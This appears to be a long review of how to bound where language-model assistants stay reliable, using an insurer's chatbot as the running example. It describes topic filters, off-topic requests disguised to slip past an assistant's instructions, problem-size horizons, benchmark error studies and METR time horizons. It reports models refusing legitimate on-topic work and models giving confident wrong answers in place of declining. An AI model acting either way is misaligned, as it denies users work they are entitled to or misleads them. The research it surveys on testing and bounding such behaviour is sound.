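The guarantee reduces coverage. To bring the bound for every off-topic answer in the medical collection below 10⁻⁵, the system had to reject 15% of the on-topic answers. At the same rate, the insurer would send 1,200 of the 8,000 monthly questions inside E to human advisers, and coverage would fall from 80% to 68%. Allowing five tries roughly halved the false rejections at most thresholds but made the bound five times looser.

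Emde and colleagues also measured how much the filter lowered scores on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They gave credit only if L chose the right option and the filter accepted the reference answer. L scored 73.4% without the filter, 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. Scores were much lower on the medical parts of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. L scored 37.1% there with a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. The exam questions are on topic, but many don't resemble the research questions in G's training data. In practice that data defines the topic, so an insurer would have to train G on text like that written by its customers and advisers.

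Leaving the prompt out of G protects G from attack but also prevents it from checking whether an answer fits the question. A tax chatbot can sensibly answer "Once a year" when someone asks when a return is due, but the researchers point out that the system might also accept that answer when someone asks how often to shower. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would expose the change of topic.

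### Telling a model to stay on topic

Writing the limits into the model's instructions takes less work. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including ones for banking, human resources and medical scheduling. Each set gave a role, lists of permitted and forbidden behaviour, and a standard reply for anything else. They ran 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in all 21 roles.

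Each of these models received more than 220,000 requests in English, Chinese and Hindi. About 3,000 were on topic, and about 10,000 were plainly off-topic questions from MMLU. The remaining 211,000 were the same off-topic questions, which another language model had disguised as relevant to the assistant's role. The researchers also tested six closed models in English.

Averaged over the twelve open models in their main English comparison, the assistants accepted 88% of on-topic requests. They refused 70% of the plain off-topic requests and 26% of the disguised ones. The averages hide large differences, as these English results show:

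| Model | Accepted, on topic | Refused, plainly off topic | Refused, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

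Mistral had high refusal rates, but it also refused more than a quarter of legitimate requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which both now have successors, did well on all three measures. Opus still answered about one in twenty plainly off-topic questions.

Lei and colleagues combine the three rates into one score that gives equal weight to plain and disguised off-topic requests. An insurer's customers would send a very different mix, with few disguised requests unless people discovered they could use a powerful model for free. The separate rates are more useful because the insurer can weight them by its own traffic.

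Answering one off-topic request also made the model more likely to answer others. In the human-resources role, Llama-3.3 initially refused 99.6% of plain off-topic requests and 68.9% of disguised ones. After it had answered one disguised request, its refusal rates for the next request in the conversation fell to 53.0% and 2.8%. An insurer that tested only opening questions would miss this drop.

The researchers tried two remedies, each a short instruction added after the user's request. The first tells the model to go back to its original instructions before responding. It raised Llama-3.3's refusal of disguised requests from 4% to 85%, while acceptance of on-topic requests fell only from 99.6% to 98.3%. But it also cut on-topic acceptance from 97% to 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 67% to 19% for Mistral in Hindi. The second tells the model to reduce the request to its simplest form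 and then respond. With this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still accepted 82% of on-topic requests, but Llama-3.3's refusal of disguised requests rose only to 37%. For GPT-5, either instruction raised refusal of disguised requests from 63% to about 74% and lowered on-topic acceptance by less than one percentage point.

Lei and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning made models more susceptible to off-topic requests, but their figures are mixed. With reasoning switched on, refusal of disguised requests in English fell from 17% to 4% in the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 but rose from 24% to 93% in the 30-billion-parameter version. I doubt deployers can predict such differences, so they have little alternative to testing their particular combination of model, instructions and language.

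### Requests that are only partly allowed

Sorting requests by topic assumes that each one is wholly inside or wholly outside the envelope. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 cases from deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one of the organisation's rules. For example, someone with diabetes might ask a company's chatbot which of the company's lunches to choose. If the rules allow the chatbot to describe products but not to give personal medical advice, it should answer only part of the question.

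The researchers created 30 fictional companies with 882 rules in total, and 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For each request, they specified what the response had to provide and what it had to avoid, and another language model marked the responses against these requirements. They tested nine models available by June 2026. GPT-5.5 did best, with errors on 15.9% of requests, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 18.3%. The average error rate was 33.1%, and the highest was 49.3%.

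When Liu and colleagues split the requests so that only one rule applied to each, the error rate fell to between 2.4% and 4.2% for the five models they retested. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the error rate was 29% for the shortest quarter of the combined requests and 31% for the longest. For seven of the nine models, the hardest rules were those that require a step before the answer. An example would be an insurer's rule that the assistant must confirm a customer's identity before discussing a policy.

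The researchers also sent 30 requests of this kind to each of three municipal chatbots already in public use, and 44 of the 90 responses failed. They designed all these requests to combine rules, so the figures don't estimate error rates in ordinary use, but the figures do suggest that the boundary is still not easy to enforce with newer models.

A customer might ask the insurer's assistant, "My kitchen has flooded. What am I covered for, and is it worth claiming?" The question about cover belongs inside E, but the insurer may want a person to advise on whether to claim. It could send every mixed question to an adviser, a rule that would be simple to state and audit. But if nearly half of its questions were mixed, as in the researchers' sample, that would remove much of the reason for having an assistant. Otherwise, E has to include parts of requests, and the assistant has to work out which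 parts it can answer.

### On topic and wrong

An assistant can stay on topic and still give a wrong answer. OffTopicEval counts an on-topic request as a success if the model doesn't refuse it, whether or not the answer is right. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID's guide model often can't distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings, and they describe the method as suited to "shushing" a model rather than aligning it.

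An assistant might tell a customer that their house can stand empty for 60 days when their policy allows only 30. Both answers are ordinary insurance text, and G has no access to the customer's policy, so it might well give them the same probability. VALID could then be slightly more likely to reject the correct answer. If L gives "30" a probability of 0.9 and "60" a probability of 0.05, and the answers are otherwise identical, the ratio for "30" is 18 times higher, which puts it closer to rejection. L will seldom write "60" in this case, but when it does, the filter is less likely to stop it.

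A topic filter can still help an insurer bound its errors, because it keeps out questions that the tests didn't cover. Suppose the filter lets through 5% of the 2,000 monthly questions outside E, and the assistant gets half of those wrong, giving 50 wrong answers. If the assistant only just meets its 0.1% limit inside E, it gives about eight wrong answers there. Most of the errors then come from questions the filter should have blocked, so the insurer should work on the filter first. If the assistant instead gets 2% of the questions inside E wrong, it gives 160 wrong answers that even a perfect topic filter wouldn't prevent.

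To reduce those 160, the insurer needs a boundary between the questions its model answers correctly and the ones it doesn't, and these may have the same topic. Mock and colleagues describe a task in which a language model reads about a series of coin flips and works out which side faces up. The domain includes descriptions with at most two flips but excludes a description with three, although all of them are about the same coin.

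## The largest problem size a model solves without error

A limit on the number of coin flips is a limit on the size of a problem. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes a way to find such a limit for a given model. The tester fixes the model, the task and the exact wording of the prompt, and decides what counts as the size of a problem. The model then attempts every problem of size 1, every problem of size 2 and so on, until it makes a mistake. The zero-error horizon (ZEH) is the last size it completes without one. If T_n is the set of all problems of size n or less, and C is the set that the model answers correctly, then

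ZEH = max{n : T_n ⊆ C}

The definition assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer each time.

In January 2026, Sato published horizons for the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, a flagship OpenAI model. The case counts below follow from the definitions.

| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | Cases up to the horizon | First error |
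| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply two whole numbers | the larger number | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (should be 10,414) |
| Parity: is the number of 1s even or odd? | characters | 4 | 30 | answered "odd" for 11000 |
| Are the parentheses balanced? | characters | 10 | 2,046 | accepted an unbalanced string of 11 |
| Graph colouring: how few colours keep linked points different? | points | 4 | 75 | answered 3 for a graph that needs 2 |

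A horizon of 4 on one task can't be compared directly with a horizon of 126 on another, because they cover different numbers of problems. For multiplication, a horizon of 126 covers 126² = 15,876 products, since each number can be anything from 1 to 126. For parity, a horizon of 4 covers only 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 strings. (The figure of 75 counts graphs separately even if they differ only in how their points are numbered.) The errors are still striking; for example, a string of 11 parentheses can't balance, because 11 is odd.

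Passing every case is stronger evidence than passing a random sample. By the 3/n rule, 15,876 random tests without an error would support an upper limit of about 0.02% on the error rate, and only for the mix of requests sampled. Sato's test covers every product up to 126 × 126, so the error rate there is zero however often each product comes up. If the insurer had a region like this, a storm could change the mix of questions inside it without causing errors.

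Testing each product once is enough only if the model repeats its answers exactly. If its output is partly random, as a chatbot's usually is, one right answer to 127 × 81 doesn't rule out a wrong one later. Showing that the error rate on each of the 15,876 products is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests per product, or 48 million in total.

### Where the errors fall

Sato also tested Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99. The versions with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters made 140 and 141 errors, so both scored 98.6%, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The 3-billion version was more accurate than the 1.5-billion version (79.3% compared with 75.9%) but had a lower horizon (15 compared with 20).

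A single error on a small problem can sharply lower a model's horizon. Sato gives the example of a model with a horizon of 100. A slightly different version that got one problem of size 10 wrong would have a horizon of 9. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in an alarm, which seems right, but it also makes the horizon a poor guide to how well a model usually does.

The larger models' errors aren't scattered at random. If the 32-billion version's 140 errors were, it would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 1,089 products up to 33 × 33 right. Sato's explanation is that small models rely on memorised products, while larger ones do something closer to long multiplication and make mistakes when carrying. In the largest version, 90% of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, compared with 58% in the smallest. Where the errors fall matters for an envelope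 because a limit on problem size helps only if larger problems are more likely to go wrong.

Even then, stopping at the horizon excludes many problems the model can solve. If all 9,801 products were equally likely, an envelope ending at 33 would cover only 11% of them, yet the 32-billion-parameter version gets 98.4% of the rest right. Anyone who could tolerate a few errors would set the limit much higher.

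### Wording, reasoning and calculators

Sato repeated the multiplication test with five wordings of the prompt, such as "Compute a x b" and "What is the product of a and b?" The horizon of the 14-billion version ranged from 26 to 43. The 32-billion version scored 33 with four of the wordings and 46 with the other, above the 72-billion version's 40. The gap between 33 and 42 therefore partly reflects the choice of prompt.

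For safety-critical uses, Sato recommends trying several prompts and taking the lowest horizon, though another wording might give an even lower one. A developer can avoid this problem by having a program insert the numbers into one fixed prompt, but customers who type their own questions will use wordings that nobody has tested.

Sato's figures for GPT-5.2 almost certainly describe the model without step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists "none" as the default reasoning effort, and the model accepts a temperature setting, which controls how random its output is, only when reasoning is off. Sato also tried the reasoning version informally through the web interface on 22 January 2026 and found that it often still accepted an unbalanced string, but gave no error rate.

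Reasoning models have limits of their own, but these may not have a sharp edge. In September 2026, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, reported tests of five models from the older DeepSeek-R1-Distill family. The tasks included parity, checking brackets and adding lists of numbers, with 100 random problems at each of 12 sizes. Success fell roughly exponentially as the problems grew. For addition, the curve was approximately

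P(correct) ≈ exp(−n / ν)

where n is the number of figures to add and ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. (The full formula also allows for a starting point below 100% and a floor above zero.) On this simplified curve, the largest model would get about 3% of ten-number sums wrong, and 0.5% of two-number sums. No size would meet the insurer's 0.1% limit. A sample of 100 problems can't reliably distinguish 0.5% from zero, so the curve is only a guess at such small sizes. But if it is roughly right, a clean run on small problems is partly luck, and a second run might end sooner.

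The closest test of newer models uses a different task, counting identical items in a sequence. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested 205 models and defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact answer. In results from the second half of 2026, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

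These capacities would usually be longer than the zero-error horizon, because in 284 of 296 measurements the first wrong answer was an isolated slip, after which the model went back to counting correctly. The first version of the study, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), used another limit, which allowed an average error of just under 5% of the length. Anyone who gives a maximum size in an assurance case has to specify which of these limits it is.

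Small changes in format had a large effect on capacity. One frontier model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. Repeated scans of the same model could also differ by 20 to 30%.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair. On a task of tracking objects as they swapped places, reasoning raised the limit by a median factor of 4.6. Their explanation is that a model can write down where each object is, but can't match a note to one of many identical items. A developer therefore has to measure the limit for each task with the settings customers will get. Answers may not be repeatable, since the temperature setting had no effect on 33 of the models.

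A calculator changes the multiplication result more than reasoning is likely to. Sato says that a model with a calculator might have an infinite horizon, but warns that it may not use the calculator for small numbers, or may mishandle its output. The insurer could have ordinary software do all the arithmetic. Suppose a customer asks how much she would get for three ruined chairs worth £127 each, with an excess of £100 (the part of a claim that the customer pays). The software will subtract correctly, but the assistant still has to work out whether the excess applies once, which gives £281, or to each chair, which gives £81, and the right choice doesn't depend on the size of the numbers.

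### Safe zones around a prompt

When requests have no natural size, a developer can instead measure how far a new request is from one already tested. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) does this for prompts that ask for computer programs.

Variations of a prompt can be sorted by their distance from the original. The minimal distance to failure is the distance to the nearest variation on which the model fails. The maximal safe distance is the distance to the furthest variation that the model handles correctly, provided that it also handles every closer one. The two distances are equal for images, which can change by tiny amounts, but they can differ for text, which has gaps between variations. If a prompt has paraphrases at distances 1, 2 and 4, and the model fails only on the last, the maximal safe distance is 2 and the minimal distance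 to failure is 4.

The experiment used 900 Java programming tasks. For each one, software replaced up to five words with words that people use in similar contexts, producing an average of 236 paraphrases. The researchers tested these in order of distance from the original and stopped at the first failure, which took fewer than 17 queries on average. They report that a model typically failed after two or three changed words. When they sorted the paraphrases by the number of words changed, the first failure came after an average of 1.1 to 1.4 changed words, depending on the model. For more complex programs, smaller changes were enough to cause a failure.

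The four models were Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, all since superseded, so newer models may well tolerate more rewording. The method also has problems that a better model wouldn't solve. The zone is safe only if the test includes every relevant variation within that distance, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that developers can check this only informally. Their variations leave out spelling mistakes and changes of sentence structure. Whether one paraphrase is closer to the original than another also depends on which of ten distance measures the tester uses.

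Some of the failures may not be model errors. One paraphrase turns "replace a specified character with another character" into "replace a specified protagonist while another character". The researchers deliberately kept such sentences because real users also choose words badly. But a new word can change the meaning, as replacing "flood" with "leak" would if an insurance policy covered only one of them. The model should then write a different program, which the test would count as a failure.

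By the paper's formal definition, a model fails when its program behaves differently from the one it wrote for the original prompt. An assistant that gave the same wrong answer however customers phrased the question would therefore have a large safe zone.

### Can the insurer test everything?

The length of a question made little difference to the error rate in Liu and colleagues' test of company chatbots, so word count, the obvious measure of size for the insurer's questions, may not be a useful one. There are also far too many possible questions to test them all. A vocabulary of just 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different ten-word strings. If only one in a billion made sense, a computer checking a billion a second would still need about 30,000 years to check those. Sato found ways to speed up the multiplication test as much as tenfold, but the same gain would extend the parity test by only about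 three characters, because the number of strings doubles with each extra character.

The insurer could limit the number of possible questions by replacing the text box with menus. Six versions of the policy, 40 causes of damage and eight combinations of optional cover would give 1,920 questions, and experts could check the answer to every one. But the insurer could then store the correct answers and show them to customers without running the model. Sato's tasks have the same problem, because marking 15,876 products requires a program that can multiply. Anyone who can check every case usually already has a more reliable source of answers than the model.

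Sato's best reply is that simple tasks turn up inside complicated ones. A model working through a long financial question may multiply two numbers without calling a calculator, and a short horizon is a good reason to worry about that step. But a horizon holds only for one fixed prompt, and the text around the multiplication will be different each time. Horizons are therefore much better at showing that an envelope is too wide than at showing that it is safe.

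Measuring a safe zone around each of 3,000 tested questions wouldn't help the insurer much, because a zone only a word or two wide would cover little beyond near-copies of those questions. To cover more, the insurer needs an ordering that works for questions it has never seen. Its staff could rate how hard each kind of question is, but their ratings would give an error-free region only if the model made no mistakes on the questions they found easy.

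## A five-task study of errors on questions people find easy

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a region in 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 and found none. The models did better on easy questions than on hard ones but still made mistakes on the easiest questions in the test, and people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

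The study covered ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. Developers had "shaped up" the others with further training, for example to follow instructions or give answers that people prefer. The researchers wanted to know whether making models larger and shaping them up had also made their errors easier to predict.

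### Putting difficulty on one scale

The study used five tasks, each with a measure of difficulty that has nothing to do with any model.

| Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty | Example | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition, up to 100 digits | 3,142 | number of carries | 24427 + 7120 | 35 |
| Anagrams, 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | number of letters | efe | 18 |
| Largest city within a given distance of another | 2,341 | how little known the named city is | within 27 km of Toronto | 92 |
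| Multiple-choice science, basic to graduate level | 1,544 | existing human ratings | what happens to light in a diamond | 37 |
| Transforming information | 730 | length of the text and amount of change | find the domain in an email address | 39 |

The score puts all five tasks on the same scale. In a first survey, the researchers recorded how hard people expected questions to be and how well they did on them. For most of the tasks, the researchers picked the measure of difficulty that best matched people's expectations. They then fitted a curve to convert each measure into a number from 0 to 100, which estimates how often an average person would fail. The sum in the table needs one carry and scores 35, so people expected an average person to get such sums wrong about a third of the time.

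"Easy" is therefore relative. Even a three-letter anagram, the minimum length, has a difficulty score of 18, and the paper's three example city questions all score above 90. Zhou and colleagues say scores run high on some tasks because most participants weren't experts, and they advise caution about small differences. Their results are weaker evidence about questions that nearly everyone finds trivial.

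Each model received every question in 15 wordings, which the researchers took from or based on textbooks, exams and websites. The paper gives the example of a model that fails when a user types "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =".

Simple programs then classified about 4.2 million answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An avoidant answer might be a refusal, an explanation of why the model can't help, or text that doesn't address the question.

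### Errors at the easy end

Every model got fewer questions right as the difficulty scores rose, and the correlation was high everywhere except for BLOOM on addition. An insurer that had only its staff's difficulty ratings could still use them to rank questions by risk.

But no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions, after a correction for lucky guesses in the science task. The GPT models also failed on some of the easiest anagrams, city questions and transformations. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The researchers call it "difficulty discordance" when a model solves very hard questions but still fails simple ones.

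There was one clear exception. On science questions, GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easy end up to medium difficulty.

The researchers checked whether a few bad wordings caused the errors, since a developer could then find a safe region by choosing a better prompt. Shaped-up models were generally less sensitive to wording, but some sensitivity remained at all levels of difficulty. Some wordings also produced fewer errors on hard questions but more on easy ones, so a developer who tunes a prompt on hard questions could make results on easy ones worse without noticing.

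Zhou and colleagues also gave each model a concordance score, which measures how sharply accuracy falls as questions get harder. It is highest for a model that gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. If one model gets 95% of the easier half of a test right and 5% of the harder half, while another gets 97% and 80%, the second makes fewer errors in both halves but has the lower concordance score, because its accuracy falls less sharply. The most powerful models in the study scored no better on concordance than the others, but this alone doesn't show that they were worse on easy questions, and the error rates at each level of difficulty are better evidence.

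### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A model that can't answer a question does little harm if it declines. The raw models often avoided questions, usually by producing text that wasn't an answer. Shaped-up models avoided questions much less often, and GPT-4 almost never did. Correct answers and plausible wrong ones replaced the avoidant responses.

Suppose an old assistant gets 50 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 10 wrong. Its replacement gets 75 right, avoids none and gets 25 wrong. The replacement is more accurate, but it gives customers two and a half times as many wrong answers.

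Ideally, a model would decline to answer more often as questions got harder. The last three GPT models showed a weak tendency to do this on anagrams, city questions and science, as did a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. But refusals rarely rose faster than wrong answers, so the models weren't safe to rely on for hard questions either.

A second survey tested whether people catch the errors. Participants marked each model answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a fairly wide range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. On the other tasks, there were very few difficulty levels at which people accepted wrong answers rarely enough to call those levels safe. Participants could tell when a question was hard, but they didn't reject more answers as difficulty rose.

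This is a problem for an insurer that plans to have staff review the assistant's answers. To check an answer about how long a house may stand empty, an adviser has to find the right clause in the right version of the policy, which is harder than checking that a word uses all the letters of an anagram.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused some of this by training models on harder material and by penalising answers that sound uncertain. They suggest training models on data about which questions people find hard and which errors they miss. Moros-Daval, a co-author, has since pursued a more modest goal in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025). She wants to define a "safe operating area" in which users get either a correct answer to a straightforward question or an "I don't know".

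The researchers acknowledge two further limits. They didn't know how often each wording occurs in real use, so their error rates don't describe what any actual group of users would encounter. They also left out models that, like today's leading ones, use tools or sophisticated reasoning.

In an online document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tried questions from the study on four later models, including two of OpenAI's first reasoning models. One of these, o1-preview, unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the reasoning models gave a wrong answer after working for a long time, sometimes two minutes or more. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show that newer models could still fail easy questions while solving harder ones, but not how often this happened.

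### Cleaner labels and newer models

Some apparent model errors are mistakes in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave several models questions from 15 older benchmarks. They inspected every question that at least one model seemed to get wrong, corrected the answer key where necessary, and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. One removed question described a barn with ten stalls and later referred to "the twenty stalls".

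The cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The researchers tested 24 models and settings available by January 2025, and nearly all of them still made real errors on nearly every benchmark. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

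Some errors followed patterns that human ratings of difficulty would not reveal. One problem asks how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 on the grounds that there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number, though people don't find division harder when the answer is prime.

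Faulty answer keys also affect hard tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that benchmark flaws accounted for 63% of the error cases its experts audited. Current models are therefore better at hard physics than their published scores suggest, which makes their failures on simple questions look stranger.

Those failures continued in 2026. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, some models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions that ask for a plan or calculation but contain something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, pointing out the problem and refusing to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5.

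The researchers rewrote and selected questions until a strong model failed on them, so the error rates don't reflect everyday use. Models did worse when a question contained more irrelevant numbers, and they often stated the relevant fact correctly when asked about it separately. These failures should still interest the insurer, because a customer describing a flood may well include dates, room sizes and prices that have no bearing on whether the policy covers it.

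The gap between people and models can be very large with images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved nine puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Three people are too few for a precise human score, but a larger group would hardly close a gap of that size. Both models now have successors that may do better, but an insurer that lets customers upload photographs still shouldn't assume that ratings of written questions predict how well a model handles pictures.

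### Few errors, though not none

Zhou and colleagues conclude that there is "no difficulty range for which errors are improbable". This is stronger than saying that they found no range without errors, and their data support it less well.

The study split each task's questions into 30 groups of equal size, from easiest to hardest. For addition, a group contains about 105 questions, each asked in 15 wordings, which gives roughly 1,570 answers. One wrong answer would show that the group isn't error-free, even though the error rate would be only 0.06%. A perfect result would count as little more than 105 tests, because rewordings aren't independent, and could only support an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate. The study could easily rule out an error-free region, but it was too small to confirm a region with an error rate below 0.1%.

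This hardly matters for the LLaMA models, which failed to answer more than 40% of the easiest questions correctly. It matters much more for GPT-4 on science and for the newer models. The study also looked for safe regions along only one difficulty scale per task, so a boundary based on something else might have worked better.

The cleaned benchmarks suggest that low-error regions exist. Three of them contain only the simplest arithmetic problems, 421 in all. The counts that Vendrow and colleagues published for these three add up to 17 errors in about 10,100 answers across the 24 models and settings, or 0.17%. Eleven of the 24 made no errors. For any one of those eleven, 421 correct answers support an upper limit of about 0.7% on its error rate, which is useful but much looser than the insurer wants.

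Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested three small models much more extensively. They turned grade-school problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. A model answered each version several times, and its most common answer counted as its final answer. One template is about finding the combined length of the remoras attached to a fish, as a percentage of the fish's length. On this template, with 16 answers per version, the models failed on 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061% of cases, all within the insurer's 0.1% limit.

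For some combinations of model and template, the researchers saw no failures in a million simulated trials, which puts the failure rate below about 0.0005% at 99% confidence. The simulation reused stored answers, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. Still, these error rates are very low, and the models were far from the best available.

However, a low failure rate on one template doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed on 2.59% of cases in another template, about 80 times its rate on the fish problem, although both templates are grade-school mathematics. Failures also clustered within templates. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one of these failures, the model multiplied 84 by 2/7 and got 12 instead of 24.

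A guarantee about average error can hide a cluster like this, as it could with the flood questions. Asking the model several times wouldn't help the affected customers much, because the model would tend to repeat the mistake.

Clustering does reduce the number of tests needed to measure rare errors. Kim and colleagues first learn which values tend to cause failures, then test those more often and correct for the imbalance. If they sample a version ten times as often as normal, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer tests than random sampling for the same precision, though the reduction was usually less than twentyfold. The method needs questions with clearly defined blanks, so the insurer could use it more easily for sums and policy limits than for customers' free text.

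### Where people expect a model to fail

Human-judged difficulty also affects how people use a model that has no formal envelope. They try a few questions and decide what else to trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this kind of reasoning. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, from law to logic puzzles.

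For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other. When people did revise their estimates, the changes were fairly consistent, and a small language model could learn to predict them from the questions. Wrong answers tended to change beliefs more than right ones. For example, people who saw a model fail a basic question about colours were likely to doubt it on a complex chemistry question, but a correct answer to the basic question made little difference.

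This is a sensible way to judge a person, but it can go wrong with a model. Llama 2 correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. It then got a short calculation wrong. In a hypothetical case from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who concludes that it is good at mathematics in general will give it single-variable problems, and may get more wrong answers than a user of the first.

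Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with people's expectations, using the small language model to stand in for the participants. Their score is higher when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful about those that turn out wrong. GPT-4 scored highest for a user willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, and lowest for a user who requires 99%. The ranking at 99% means little, because the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, but all of them were notably low. At that setting the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, so these scores imply that people would have given the models about a 60% chance of being right on questions the models got wrong.

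In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested with 577 adults in the United States whether people become wary of a model after seeing it fail at something simple. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

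People bid less after more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. But the standard error was about a cent, so the true effect of difficulty could be two or three cents, about as large as the effect of two extra errors.

People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI were an exception. Among them, those who saw five errors bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, but Anthis and colleagues suggest that people with weaker expectations about AI may react more strongly to failures that no person would make. They also point out that the pattern of errors was easy to see in their experiment. The insurer's customers would see only their own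 few questions, and often wouldn't learn that an answer was wrong until they made a claim.

The insurer therefore can't count on customers to keep the assistant within its limits. Staff ratings could help it decide where to start, but it would still need about 3,000 clean tests on the questions staff call easy, and a separate search for clusters of errors among them. A new employee and an adviser with ten years' experience may also disagree about which questions are easy, which is one reason to measure how long a task takes people instead.

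## Human task time as a limit for AI agents

METR, a research non-profit, uses human task time to measure AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models have a 50% time horizon of up to 27 hours, meaning that they complete about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person that long. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

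A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

Suppose the insurer wants an agent to settle small claims by reading the customer's invoices, checking the policy and arranging the payment. The insurer could limit the agent to claims that a trained handler would settle within a certain number of minutes, if it knew what limit would keep the error rate low enough.

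### How METR measures a horizon

Most of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful human attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Each agent attempts each task about six times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

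METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

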